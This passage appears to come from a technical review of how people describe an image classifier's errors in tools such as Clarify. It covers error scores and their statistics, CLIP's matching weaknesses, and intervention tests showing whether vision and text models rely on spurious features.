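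They argue that people find it easier to spot mistakes than to state rules. They also point out that a model that already works well may have only a few serious faults, whereas a full account of what it should look at would be very long. Flock's results fit the first argument, since workers had little idea which of their features mattered. A page of errors shows people where the model fails, so they don't have to judge which features matter.

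Another risk of asking for useful features is that they can still be spurious. In Flock, "contains flowers" was the feature most strongly correlated with Monet, but flowers don't make a painting a Monet. A classifier that relied on them would misclassify Sisley's paintings of flowers, much as the bird classifier misclassifies landbirds over water. Flock keeps features that predict the labels in its data, so it may teach a classifier new misconceptions.

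Negative knowledge also has limits. If a model is poor overall, its errors may have no common theme. Telling a model to ignore the water also helps little if it cannot detect anything about the bird itself. Lee and colleagues' claim that faults are easier to name is plausible, but their trial did not test it because they did not ask a second group to write rules for the same task.

### A sentence with a blank in it

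In Clarify, people complete one sentence: "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." The wording avoids terms like "feature" and "model failure", which many users would not know. It also keeps answers short, and the word "often" makes it clear that a few exceptions do not matter.

The sentence mentions only the pictures the AI got wrong, so someone can fill in the blank without looking at the ones it got right. This may be why some participants wrote "birds". The words "have ____ in it" also suggest an object, although the difference might be the lighting, the viewpoint or something missing. Several participants wrote "no water" anyway. A wording such as "The AI is wrong more often when the image has ____" would at least imply a comparison, but nobody seems to have tested alternatives.

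### What participants wrote

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online. All were native English speakers with some programming experience, and they did not need to know any machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of the two datasets, birds and celebrity faces. Most of their phrases fall into a few kinds:

| Kind of phrase | Examples | How it divides the class |
|---|---|---|
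| Useful | "forest", "trees", "men" | Fits many errors and fewer correct predictions |
| Too general | "birds", "wings", "hair" | Fits nearly every picture |
| Restates the class | "golden hair", "fair hair" for blond faces | Fits typical members of the class, which the model mostly gets right |
| Chained | "dark backgrounds and a lot of trees" | May work well, but hides which part matters |

Many participants found a useful phrase. The best-scoring phrase was "forest", "forests" or "trees" for at least ten people on the bird task, and "men" for at least eight on the face task. On the bird task, some wrote "water" instead, which describes the opposite group of pictures. This can also work, because the retraining step uses both the pictures that match a phrase and those that do not.

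On the face task, at least four people's best-scoring phrases described darker shades of blond. Lee and colleagues count this as a discovery because earlier work on the dataset had focused on gender. The model did consistently get these faces wrong, but hair colour defines the class, so a dark shade of blond is not a spurious feature. These faces are close to the boundary between the classes, where the labels may be debatable.

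People wrote chained phrases partly because they did not know how much detail to give. One participant tried to keep phrases short and scored well with "men", but found that some pictures needed a combination. Clarify computes a single CLIP similarity for the whole phrase, so a good score for "dark backgrounds and a lot of trees" does not show whether the darkness or the trees made the difference. Entering "dark backgrounds" and "trees" separately would help show which it was.

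### Why good phrases are hard to get

Lee and colleagues found it difficult to explain to people how general a phrase should be. Some answers were as vague as "the model is wrong", and others just described the class. Someone shown a goat, a kangaroo and a car might say that two of them are animals or, more narrowly, that two are mammals. Zou and colleagues' analysis shows that if everyone gives the more general answer, it takes far more random comparisons to uncover the narrower categories. If someone writes a phrase like "birds", an interface could show that it fits almost every picture among both the correct and the incorrect predictions.

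Some participants noticed only visually obvious things, such as a large object. The bird backgrounds are easy for them to spot, because a forest fills most of the picture. A small metal token in the corner of an X-ray would be much easier to miss. Adaptive selection might help, because it removes the obvious differences once someone has named them.

Lee and colleagues also suspect some people struggled because they had no idea what the model could do. Someone who assumes the model sees as people do will look for things that would confuse a person. Phrases such as "sunglasses", "motion blur" and "people not facing the camera" fit this explanation, though participants may just have seen these things among the errors. One participant knew the task was to find the AI's weakness but said "finding that weakness was hard", and resorted to trying related topics and things visible in the pictures.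 A short example of a model relying on an image's background might give people a better idea of what to look for.

### Free text compared with simpler feedback

Typing a phrase takes more effort than clicking on a wrong picture, and the extra effort may not be worthwhile. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of correcting descriptions of short videos. The final sample was 136 people with a median age of 20, who took part for extra credit. Each person used one method on up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. Half the descriptions were correct, and the rest contained at least one error.

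One group only said whether the description was right. The second marked the words that were wrong, the third replaced them, and the fourth could write anything. The researchers scored each response by the share of the description's parts, such as the person, action and object, that the participant got right. Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing freely took longest, with no significant difference between them.

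Free text had the highest quality score overall. The scoring favoured it somewhat, because people could earn extra points for adding correct details, which the yes-or-no and marking groups could not do. In the last quarter of the session, however, people writing freely became quicker, and their scores fell below those of people marking or replacing words. Shahriari and colleagues think fatigue or boredom is a likely reason.

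They then used the feedback to train two video models to judge whether a description was accurate:

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the best results for both models, but the test set had only ten clips, so the smaller differences mean little. The models received the person's feedback along with the description, so the results partly reflect how well a model uses that feedback. The large gain from a plain yes or no is still notable given how little work it takes.

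Shahriari and colleagues also had a language model turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. When people had supplied the right words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. But accuracy fell from 65% to 26% when people had only said yes or no, because the language model made up reasons that were often wrong.

The comparison applies only partly to Clarify. Shahriari and colleagues' participants corrected one description at a time, whereas Clarify's users write a phrase that covers many pictures. Yes-or-no answers about single pictures, however many, would not produce a description of the forest behind the birds. Fatigue is also unlikely to matter much in a task that takes under three minutes, but it could matter for someone working through a hundred ImageNet classes. For that longer task, it may be better to let people choose from suggested keywords and write their own phrase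 only when none fits.

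## Scoring a description against the data

Once someone has typed a phrase, the program can check it against the model's predictions, which helps newcomers who cannot yet tell a good phrase from a poor one. In most of the examples here, a model has labelled 60 squares from the validation set, 40 correctly and 20 as ovals, and someone has suggested "red" to describe the errors.

### How Clarify computes the error score

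Clarify computes the CLIP similarity between "red" and each of the 60 pictures, and a picture matches the phrase if its similarity is above a threshold. Suppose the best threshold gives this result:

| | Matches "red" | Does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct predictions | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The program treats the phrase as a rule for predicting where the model fails. Every match counts as a predicted error, and every other picture as a predicted success. Here the rule catches 16 of the 20 errors (80%) and correctly leaves out 36 of the 40 correct predictions (90%). The average of these two rates is the class-balanced accuracy, 0.85. Lee and colleagues rescale it so that a useless rule gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

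error score = 2 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.70

A quicker way to get the same number is to subtract the share of correct predictions that match from the share of errors that match: 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

Averaging the two rates stops the larger group from dominating the score. A phrase that matched no pictures would be right about 40 of the 60, and about nearly all of them in a class where the model rarely fails, so its ordinary accuracy could be high. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, which gives it an error score of 0.

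The user can set the threshold after looking at a sample of pictures, or the program can pick the threshold with the highest error score. The automatic choice is convenient, but it lets the model's errors influence which pictures count as red. If a few brownish squares happen to be among the errors, the program may pick a threshold that counts them as red.

Lee and colleagues call the score a rough guide for users and do not use it in the training formula. It still affects the retrained model, because Clarify retrains on the highest-scoring phrase for each class.

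### Telling a misread word from a wrong idea

Besides the score, the interface shows the pictures that match the phrase on the right and the rest on the left. The user needs both because a score can be low either when CLIP misjudges which pictures fit the phrase or when the phrase fits wrong and correct predictions at similar rates. Suppose CLIP handles "red" badly and matches it to 6 wrong and 10 correct predictions. The score is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Then suppose the user types "large", and CLIP correctly finds the large squares, which include 10 wrong and 20 correct predictions. The score is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

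The two scores are almost the same, but the pictures look different. With "red", the user sees blue squares among the matches and red ones on the other side, so it makes sense to try "crimson" or "red square". With "large", all the matches are large, so rewording would be pointless, and the user should return to the original display to look for another difference.

A high score also needs a look at the pictures, as this table shows:

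| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| The matches fit the phrase | The phrase is a good candidate | The phrase does not separate the errors, so look for another difference |
| The matches do not fit the phrase | Something else separates the errors, so find a better name for it | CLIP misreads the phrase, so reword it |

The bottom-left case is easy to miss. If the description "red" mostly matched dim pictures, it could score well because the model fails in poor light. The user would have found a useful division of the pictures but described it incorrectly.

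Under this formula, a phrase that describes the opposite group scores badly even when it is just as informative. If "blue" matched the 4 wrong and 36 correct predictions that "red" left out, its score would be 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. The program would then look for a better threshold and probably choose one where hardly anything matches, giving a score near 0. An interface could detect this and suggest describing the other group.

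Small details of the display matter too. One participant in Clarify's trial kept having to search the table of earlier guesses to find the latest phrase's score, and suggested highlighting that phrase.

### Performance gap, coverage and error ratio

The error score combines how much worse the model does on the matching pictures with how many of its errors occur on them. A developer may want to know these separately, and other measures report them one at a time.

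*Where Does My Model Underperform?* defines the performance gap as the model's accuracy on the whole class minus its accuracy on the pictures that match the description. The model gets 40 of the 60 squares right (0.67) but only 4 of the 20 red ones (0.20), so the gap is 0.47. In that study, a description counted as correct if its gap was above 0.2.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide which of a language model's failures are worth teaching to its users. Coverage is the share of all errors that match the description. The error ratio is the number of matching errors divided by the number of matching correct predictions. If a description matches 16 of 20 errors and 4 correct predictions, its coverage is 16/20 = 0.80 and its error ratio is 16/4 = 4.

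Comparing "red" with three other phrases on the same 60 squares shows how the measures differ:

| Phrase | Wrong matched | Correct matched | Error score | Performance gap | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 16 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 4 |
| "dark red" | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 | undefined |
| "bright" | 18 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| "square" | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

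The performance gap is largest for "dark red", because the model gets every dark red square wrong. But the gap doesn't depend on the size of the group, so a phrase that matched a single error would also get 0.67. The gap also cannot be larger than the model's accuracy on the class, so if a model gets only 15% of a class right, no description of that class can pass the 0.2 cutoff.

Coverage has the opposite weakness. The phrase "square" gets a perfect score because it matches everything, including every error. Stringham and colleagues therefore use coverage together with the error ratio, which falls when a phrase also matches many correct predictions.

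The error ratio is undefined when a description matches no correct predictions, and it depends on the model's overall error rate. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. The model in this example is wrong on exactly a third of all squares, so even "square" would pass. They say the right cutoff depends on the use, and that a ratio of 0.33 might deserve a warning in medical diagnosis. They also multiply the error ratio by coverage to get an "error-score", which is unrelated to Clarify's error score. For "red" it would be 3.2.

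Clarify's error score is low for both "square" and a description that fits only a single misclassified picture, but it is also too low for misconceptions that cause only some of the errors. At any given threshold, the score cannot exceed the coverage, so if a model has four misconceptions that each cause a quarter of its errors, a perfect description of one scores only 0.25.

The earlier example of 1,000 waterbirds with 10 counterexamples shows the same problem. A perfect matcher for "trees" would match 6 of the 16 errors and 4 of the 984 correct predictions, giving an error score of only 0.37. But the model's accuracy is 98% on the whole class and 40% on the birds among trees, a gap of 0.58.

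The counts may be more useful than any of these measures to someone without training in statistics. For example, "The AI got 4 of the 20 red squares right, and 36 of the 40 others" shows how serious the problem is and how many pictures the claim is based on.

### How often luck produces a good score

An uninformative phrase can get an error score above 0 by chance, because the program picks the best threshold after seeing the errors. Lee and colleagues write that such phrases score 0, which would be true on average if the threshold were fixed in advance.

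We can see why by sorting the 60 squares from highest to lowest CLIP similarity, then lowering the threshold past them one at a time. Each wrong prediction adds 1/20 to a running total, and each correct one subtracts 1/40. The total starts and ends at 0, and the error score is its highest point. For "red", the total reaches 16/20 − 4/40 = 0.70 after 20 squares. For a meaningless phrase, the squares are in random order, so the total rises and falls, and its highest point is usually above 0.

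In symbols, with TPR for the share of errors that match and TNR for the share of correct predictions that do not:

error score = max over thresholds of (TPR + TNR − 1)

Statisticians call the expression in brackets the Youden index. According to *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026), its largest value is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic if higher scores never make the outcome of interest less likely. This statistic is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distributions of two samples, here the similarities of the wrong and the correct predictions. Without the condition on scores, the error score is the one-sided version of the statistic, which counts only differences in the expected direction. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) makes the same connection for a one-sided test of a single sample, and notes that the index is not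 adjusted for sample size.

This makes it possible to estimate how often a meaningless phrase gets a given score. The figures that follow are a new calculation for the example of the squares, not results from Lee and colleagues or the statistics papers. With m correct and n wrong predictions, the standard large-sample approximation is

P(score ≥ s) ≈ exp(−2s² · mn/(m + n))

For 40 correct and 20 wrong predictions, mn/(m + n) is 13.3. A meaningless phrase then typically scores around 0.15 and reaches about 0.33 in 5% of tries. It would reach 0.70 only about twice in a million tries, so the 0.70 for "red" is very unlikely to be luck.

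Lower scores become doubtful when a user tries several phrases. The chance that at least one of ten independent meaningless phrases reaches 0.33 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce that risk to 5%, the user would have to ignore scores below about 0.44. A perfect description of one of four equally common misconceptions would score 0.25, so the user couldn't distinguish it from luck.

The 5% mark depends heavily on the number of errors. It is about 0.42 with 40 correct and 10 wrong predictions, but about 0.1 with 400 correct and 200 wrong.

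The same estimate applies to the keyword screening of ImageNet described earlier. If the model misclassified 25 of a class's 50 pictures, and all 50 keywords were independent of each other and unrelated to the errors, the best keyword would typically score about 0.4.

Real phrases are not independent. "Forest", "forests" and "trees" rank the pictures in much the same order, so trying all three is less likely to produce a good score by chance than trying three unrelated phrases. But people choose their phrases after looking at the errors, which raises the risk. Someone may consider the size, position and brightness of the squares and type only the one that seems to fit. The interface records a single try, although the person has already rejected several ideas on the same pictures.

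### Checking the phrase on fresh pictures

The safest check uses pictures that weren't used to choose the phrase. A developer can hold back part of the validation set before anyone looks at it. Once the user has chosen a phrase, the program applies it to the held-out pictures with the same threshold. A meaningless phrase then scores 0 on average and is about as likely to score below 0 as above it. With another 40 correct and 20 wrong predictions, a meaningless phrase that matches a third of the pictures would score about 0.2 or more in 5% of cases, compared with 0.33 or more when the program can choose the threshold.

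Lee and colleagues similarly tested 31 features, which they had found in ImageNet's validation pictures, on ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of photographs of the same classes. The model again tended to do worse on the hard part of each class, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the 31 features.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much a second set of examples helps. Their procedure, JANUS, checks a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It compares the error rates of examples with and without each property, then shuffles the yes-or-no labels to see how large a difference could arise by chance. It tests the properties that stand out on a second set of examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

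To count false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors, so that any pattern the procedure found had to be false. With 160 examples and ten properties, the chance of at least one false alarm was 11.0% after the first set and 3.3% after the second. With 115 examples and 41 properties, it fell from 23.0% to 8.5%.

However, the procedure misses many real patterns. With 80 examples in each set, it confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points in only 8.7% of simulations. The difference had to be about 36 points for the procedure to succeed 80% of the time. For the squares, the error rate is 80% among red ones and 10% among the others, so "red" would have a good chance of passing. Detecting subtler misconceptions takes hundreds of pictures, and a failed check on a small set does not show that the description is wrong.

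*SubROC* (2025) describes a more formal version for tables of data. Its program searches one part of the data for groups on which a classifier performs unusually, then tests them on the other part by comparing each group with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, correcting for the number of groups tested. An interface for non-experts could do this in the background and report whether the phrase passed the test on new pictures.

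Fresh pictures protect against luck but not against a matcher that misreads the phrase in the same way every time.

### Where CLIP misreads pictures

CLIP tends to treat a phrase as a collection of words and pay little attention to how they fit together. In an example from *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, searching a set of giraffe pictures for "a photo of a giraffe and zebra" may return pictures that look very much like giraffes but contain no zebras. The paper's alternative is to rank each picture by how much better it fits the full description than the class name alone. In a small test with five descriptions, this raised the share of retrieved pictures that matched the description from 48% to 75%.

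The choice of search also affected the model's measured accuracy, which was 65% on pictures from the ordinary search and 35% on those from the other one. Part of the difference remained when the researchers kept only pictures that truly matched: accuracy was then 47% and 30%. CLIP seems to favour clear, typical views, which are easier for the model. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures that best fit "a photo of broccoli", compared with 58% of all broccoli pictures.

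These choices can affect whether a description counts as correct. In the study, with the cutoff fixed at 0.2, 51% of people's descriptions counted as correct in a comparison of two sets of pictures from the ordinary search. With the whole class as the baseline, 37% did, and with both that baseline and the improved search, 68% did. A performance gap that relies on CLIP is therefore only a rough estimate.

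Negation is likely to be a problem for a matcher that responds mostly to which words are present. If CLIP ignores the "no" in "no water", images of birds on water will match and the score will be low, even though the person was right. This may be why, in Clarify's trial, one participant's "no water" produced their best retrained model but wasn't their highest-scoring phrase. That is only one case, but "trees" or "land" is safer than "no water".

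Descriptions that involve counting will probably cause similar trouble. A phrase such as "three birds" may match any picture of birds, so a real misconception about flocks could get a low score.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP also has limited coverage of medical and scientific images, though they did not test it on such images. A radiographer who correctly suspects that a model relies on a metal token in the corner of X-rays might type "metal token" and get a score near 0 because CLIP cannot find the tokens. Rewording may not help, and the low score could persuade the radiographer to drop the idea.

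For a small validation set, the simplest remedy is for the person to mark the matching pictures by hand. Marking 60 pictures would take less than three minutes at the labelling speed Lee and colleagues cite for handwritten digits. The program can then compute every measure above without CLIP. It still needs an automatic matcher to divide the training set, but it can at least check that matcher's accuracy against the hand-marked pictures.

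### Newer ways to match a phrase

Since Clarify, researchers have begun to use models that can answer questions about a picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, show a model such as Qwen2.5-VL a picture and a description, with a box around the relevant object, and ask whether the description fits. The match score comes from the numbers z that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its answer:

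match score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" gets a value of 2 and "no" gets 0, the match score is 0.88. Equal values give 0.5, a natural starting point for a threshold. Raw CLIP similarity has no such midpoint. The model also processes the whole description as a question, so it can in principle handle relations such as "bicycle lying on the ground".

These models can also match a description to a picture it doesn't fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore ignore match scores below 0.5 and check whether errors become more common as the match score rises. Their program sorts the remaining pictures by match score, fits a line to many overlapping stretches of the list, and keeps the steepest slope. The steepest of many slopes may be steep by chance, much as the best of many thresholds may look good by chance, so it is still worth checking the result on new pictures. They also tried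 a rank correlation with a significance test, which avoids that particular problem.

On their own benchmark of object detection errors, 73% of the top ten pictures in a group belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The 73% is for the whole system, so it does not show how much the matcher contributed.

A question-answering model is slower to use interactively than CLIP. CLIP can compute a picture's vector once and compare it with every new phrase, while a question-answering model has to run again for each picture and phrase. That is manageable for 60 squares, but a single ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training pictures, and the model would have to run on all of them every time someone changes a word.

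The matcher can have misconceptions of its own, such as taking an umbrella as a sign of rain. Suppose a person suspects that a classifier fails on rainy scenes and types "rain". This matcher would also match sunny pictures with umbrellas. If the classifier often misclassifies pictures with umbrellas, "rain" could get a high score, even on new pictures. The only warning on the screen would be the sunny pictures among the matches.

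## Checking that the model relies on the described feature

A high error score shows that a description goes with the model's errors, and a good result on fresh pictures makes luck an unlikely explanation. Neither result shows why the errors happen. Suppose someone looks at misclassified waterbirds and writes "trees". That word could express any of three claims:

| Claim | Example | How it can be false when the claim above it is true |
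|---|---|---|
| The errors share a property | Most of the misclassified waterbirds on the screen have trees behind them | |
| The model does worse on pictures with the property | The model is less accurate on waterbirds among trees than on other waterbirds | Trees may be just as common behind the waterbirds that the model gets right |
| The model relies on the property | The trees themselves push the model's output towards "landbird" | Birds among trees may be smaller, darker or half hidden by branches |

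Looking at the errors is enough to show that they share a property. Testing whether the model does worse on pictures with that property requires measuring its accuracy on pictures that weren't chosen for being errors. Testing whether the model relies on that property requires changing the property in a picture and seeing whether the prediction changes.

The right response depends on which claims are true. If the model makes mistakes because of trees in the background, it makes sense to retrain it to be less sensitive to the background. If it makes mistakes because branches hide the birds, more pictures of partly hidden birds would help more. If the model does no worse among trees than elsewhere, effort spent on trees is wasted.

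### How often people's descriptions hold up

The user study in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested how often a model really did worse on pictures with a property that people had noticed in a group of its errors. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and picked five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every picture contained the object in question, so an error meant the model had missed it.

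The study used 60 groups of 20 pictures. Domino and PlaneSpot, the two clustering programs described earlier, supplied 20 groups each, and the other 20 groups were random samples of the model's errors. The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had worked in one. They therefore knew more about machine learning than the people Clarify is meant for.

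For each kind of object, participants first saw 40 random pictures and the model's overall accuracy. They then saw one group of 20 pictures at a time, with red borders around the model's errors. They had to write a description that fitted as many of the pictures as possible and mark the ones it fitted. Each participant described 12 groups, and three people described each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

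To test a description, the researchers searched for matching pictures with CLIP, inspected the results by hand and kept up to 40 that really matched. They found enough matching pictures to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct under the 20-point cutoff for the performance gap described earlier. The source of the pictures made a large difference:

| Source of the 20 pictures | Correct descriptions | Average number of pictures that fitted the description |
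|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The order of the three stayed the same when the researchers changed how they searched for matching pictures, so the benefit of Domino is probably real. Even so, about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were wrong. People who looked at random errors, as a developer without a clustering program might, were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

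A description isn't reliable just because it fits most of the pictures or was easy to write. The correlation between the number of matching pictures and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. Participants found PlaneSpot's groups easier to describe than random errors, but the increase in correct descriptions was too small to rule out chance.

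People also often disagreed about the theme. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two programs, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. In one of the clearer cases, all three wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. True agreement may be lower, because the researchers treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two judges did. Disagreement can be useful if a team tests all the descriptions, but a single person's description is only one of several that viewers could give for the same pictures.

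These error rates may not carry over to Clarify. The participants had no score for how well a description worked, and they did not see correct and incorrect predictions in separate panels. But they had more technical training than Clarify's participants, and their photographs showed familiar objects.

### Why a page of errors misleads

A page chosen for its errors can make a model look worse than it is, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. It can also suggest a problem that does not exist.

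Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of giraffes, and the model finds the giraffe in 830 of them. In 300 of the pictures the giraffe stands beside a fence, and the model finds 249 of those giraffes and misses 51. Its accuracy is 83% with or without a fence. A program that selects mostly errors could still fill a page with 16 of those 51 misses and four of the 249 successes. Every picture on the page would show a fence, and the model's accuracy on the page would be 20%. Most viewers would write "fence", which would fit all 20 pictures even though fences don't affect the model's accuracy.

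A program that is good at finding similar-looking errors will produce more pages of this kind, which may be why the number of matching pictures did not predict correctness. The researchers give much the same explanation.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, makes the problem worse. Someone who has written "fence" will notice fences in the next few errors and pay less attention to errors without them. Many tools encourage this by retrieving the examples most similar to those that suggested the idea. The researchers propose showing counter-evidence instead, meaning examples that contradict the description. For "fence", these would include pictures in which the model found a giraffe beside a fence. One participant asked for a way to retrieve other pictures to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". The study did not test whether counter-evidence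 improves people's descriptions, but the fence example suggests that it should.

Clarify already provides some protection, because it calculates the error score from all the validation pictures of a class. In the giraffe example, fences appear in 30% of the model's errors (51 of 170) and 30% of its correct predictions (249 of 830), so "fence" would score 0 if the matcher recognised fences perfectly.

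The interface should show totals beside the counter-evidence, because counter-evidence alone could also mislead people. In the earlier example of 1,000 waterbirds, the model had a serious misconception but still got 40% of the birds among trees right. A page showing only those successes could persuade someone to give up a correct description. A random sample of all the pictures that match the description avoids misleading people in either direction, as long as the interface marks which ones the model got right.

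### A hard subpopulation or a misconception

A model may do worse on every kind of picture that fits a description without relying on the described feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their test cases around three causes of failure, taken from a survey of published failures: misleading correlations, rare kinds of example and unreliable labels. Any of them can produce a hard subpopulation, but only a misleading correlation involves a misconception.

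Eyuboglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models for detecting collapsed lungs based their predictions on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Such models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. But lower accuracy on those patients would not by itself show that a model relies on drains. Small collapses often need no drain and are also harder to see on an X-ray, so a model that ignored drains might do worse on the same patients.

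Lee and colleagues did not make this distinction in their work on ImageNet. They found that an ordinary model did worse on the hard part of each of 31 classes, and concluded that such models "indeed rely" on the features they had described. Their most striking example is the class "sliding door". The model recognised sliding doors inside buildings but got every sliding door on a car wrong. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that sliding doors and cars seldom appear together in the training pictures, so the model treats a car as evidence against "sliding door". That is plausible, but at least two other explanations fit the same errors:

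| Explanation | Why the model gets car doors wrong | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the car | The model treats the presence of a car as evidence against "sliding door" | Adding a parked car to a picture of a patio door makes "sliding door" a less likely output |
| A rare kind of door | The model has seen few car doors, which look very different from glass doors in houses | Adding a parked car changes little, and the model still fails on close-ups of car doors |
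| An ambiguous label | The picture shows both a minivan and a sliding door, and ImageNet has a class for each | People who label the picture again often choose the same class as the model |

More than one of these explanations may be true. Counting training pictures cannot distinguish the first two, because a shortage of sliding doors on cars would produce either problem. Testing on new photographs, such as those in ImageNet-V2, cannot distinguish them either, because an unfamiliar kind of door is just as hard to recognise in a new photograph.

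Several other features on Lee and colleagues' list look more like hard subpopulations than misconceptions. "Tea cup" for the class "cup", "snow weasel" for "weasel" and "pink velvet" for "velvet" are varieties of the class, and "shaggy dog" for "briard" describes the breed. "Pond" for "terrapin" and "tall grass" for "partridge" are better candidates for spurious features, since they describe the surroundings. Lee and colleagues call the 31 cases both "hard subpopulations" and "misconceptions", but the accuracy figures alone support only the first term.

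### Changing the feature and nothing else

Changing only the suspected feature, as the definition of reliance requires, is called an intervention. For a picture x and an edited copy x′ without the feature, the effect on the model is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to label y given x. A test of "trees" would set y to "landbird" and replace the trees behind a waterbird with water. If the model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.70 before the edit and 0.25 after, Δp is −0.45. A clearly negative average over many pictures is evidence that the model relies on the background. The bird's size and pose cannot explain the change, because they are the same in both versions.

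The editing may also affect the model, for example by leaving unnatural edges around the bird. If the test uses only pictures that the model got wrong, some of them will be near misses, and almost any alteration would turn a few of those into correct predictions. A second edited copy of each picture, with different trees instead of water, can help with both problems. If the model gets 25 of 40 pictures right after a change to water but only three after a change to other trees, the water accounts for most of the improvement. If the numbers were 25 and 22, the editing would be the more likely cause.

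Some features are hard to change without changing others. Removing the car from a picture of a car's sliding door also removes most of what makes it a car door. Adding a car to a picture of a house is easier, but it tests a slightly different situation. Editing a picture of a face to change the person's apparent gender may also change their hairstyle, make-up and skin texture.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a system that automates the process. SAIA uses a language model to suggest features that an image model might rely on, then generates and edits pictures to test each suggestion. It checks its conclusion on two new sets of pictures of the object, one with the feature and one without. If the image model's scores for the two sets are too similar, SAIA uses the results to look for a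 better explanation. In one case, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The new pictures showed that the scores were highest when a child was interacting with the bear, whatever the setting.

SAIA usually finished within two to four rounds. Li and colleagues tested it on 130 models into which they had built a known dependence, and its conclusions generally became more accurate with further rounds. They also applied it to models in general use, where it found that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

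SAIA's final check compares separately generated pictures rather than two versions of the same picture. When the generator draws pedestrians on crosswalks, it may also tend to draw them closer or in better light, and those differences could affect the scores. Generated sets can show that a description predicts the model's behaviour on new pictures, but editing the crosswalk out of individual photographs would give stronger evidence that the crosswalk itself matters.

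### Correlation and reliance in text classifiers

A single feature is easier to change in a sentence than in a photograph. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used this to test whether language models rely on patterns that are common in their training data. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly old models, on the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model could do well by responding to those words without comparing the texts' meanings.

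The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns, such as a negative word in the second text. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. A program removes duplicates and faulty code, then keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. From 625 suggestions, Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten.
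3. The program finds examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. It checks whether the model gives the usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the answer is still correct.
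5. The program calculates Δp for each pair of original and rewritten examples. The model counts as relying on the pattern if the probability of the usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The third step tests whether the pattern is associated with a particular kind of error, while the last two test whether the model relies on it. All ten patterns passed the third step for both models, but only nine passed the final test for BERT and six for RoBERTa. A developer who had stopped after the third step would have concluded that RoBERTa relied on all ten.

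Four of the patterns show how little the strength of a correlation reveals about reliance:

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT, in points | BERT passes | RoBERTa passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second text has a negative word | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| The texts have opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
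| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first text, and "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its label, and a ratio of 1 means no association. For the last pattern, 83% of the examples that contain it are contradictions, compared with about a third of the rest. The odds of a contradiction are about 4.9 to 1 with the pattern and 0.49 to 1 without it, so the odds ratio is about 10.

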